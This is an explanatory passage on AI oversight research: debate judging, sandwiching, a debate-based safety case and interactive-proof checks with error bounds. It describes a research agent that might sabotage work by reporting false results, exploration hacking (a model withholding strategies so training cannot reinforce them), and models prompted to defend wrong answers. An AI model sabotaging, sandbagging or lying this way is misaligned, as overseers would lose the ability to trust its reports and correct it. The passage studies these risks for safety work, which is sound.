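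The difficulty of the questions also matters. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges of debates, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout. The better judges may have known more of the answers. If so, the trend is weak evidence about questions beyond any judge's knowledge.

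Sandwiching also works only while experts are better than the model. Once a model overtakes them, researchers have to use tasks whose answers can be verified another way, such as proofs that a program can check. But a program that can check the work can usually set the reward too, which makes an assisted human verdict unnecessary.

### What a safety argument based on debate must establish

No single experiment can show that assistance is good enough for a powerful system. A developer would need a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would require for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is supposed to make the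 agent honest. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the agent close to as good at debate as it could be.
2. An agent that good at debate rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. It can't do unacceptable harm with that few errors.

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never raise a particular objection, to keep people from learning about it. Nobody knows how to rule this out. One of the researchers' ideas is to freeze the policy and keep training its opponent. If the policy's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

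The second claim holds only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and the human judges' shared biases are small enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring these biases in trial debates on subjects like mathematics, but concede that the results may not carry over to questions without answer keys. On those questions, researchers could look for known biases but would miss any they hadn't thought of. No one knows how small the biases have to be.

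For the third claim, the developer would keep debating the agent's actions and retraining it throughout its use. The fourth depends on the agent's surroundings, which would be a data centre with no outside connection. The agent would send back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and the developer would then reset the data centre, erasing everything in it. The researchers assume that every error does as much harm as it could, because they can't tell where the reward signal fails. If the agent took 1,000 actions per run and 1% were bad, it would take about ten bad actions per run. That would probably be safe if effective sabotage needed fifty bad actions, but not if it needed five, and the argument fails where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

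The researchers themselves judged that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Among the questions they left open was whether debate training can improve a policy's answers. Google DeepMind's experiment has since shown that it can, but tested this only for mathematics with an AI judge.

### A guarantee that allows for human mistakes

A more modest aim is to guarantee a verdict on one claim at a time. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc worked out when a person can safely accept a model's claim after a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

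The guarantee depends on two numbers. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

and passes $n$ checks in a row with a probability of at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$, however cleverly the model answers.

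Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser picks one at random for each check. If a single requirement fails, $q$ is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, $\bar{q}$ is 0.991, and the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the clash at most 1% of the time. Random checks are worth using only when a false claim is certain to fail a large share of them.

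Some mathematical claims have that property. A shortcut for checking the product of two large grids of numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the whole multiplication by hand, assuming that a person gets the full calculation wrong about 6% of the time and each short check wrong less than 1% of the time. The five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the full calculation. But they are guaranteed to accept a correct product only 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.8%, because a mistake in any one check can lead the person to reject it. For the schedule, the organiser could make a mistake in any of 332 checks, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero.

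The researchers had no human participants, but they ran looser simulations in which one AI model questioned another without the prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it accepted 67% of Sonnet's right initial answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so $p-f$ in the approval formula fell from 0.52 to −0.07. A developer who had tested this pair only on GPQA Diamond would have badly overestimated it. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, still did well on the harder set, where Gemini accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

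Haiku caught deliberate lies more often than honest mistakes. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's own errors, although there were only 47 of those. This is probably because Sonnet's own errors were on questions that were hard for Haiku too, while the lies also covered easy questions. A test built on prompted lies could therefore overstate how well a judge catches honest mistakes.

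Nobody has measured $c$ for people, and an ordinary experiment wouldn't be enough to establish it. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound has to hold whatever the model does, including when it supplies accurate records in a form that is hard to check. An average success rate across participants and tasks is not evidence that the bound always holds.
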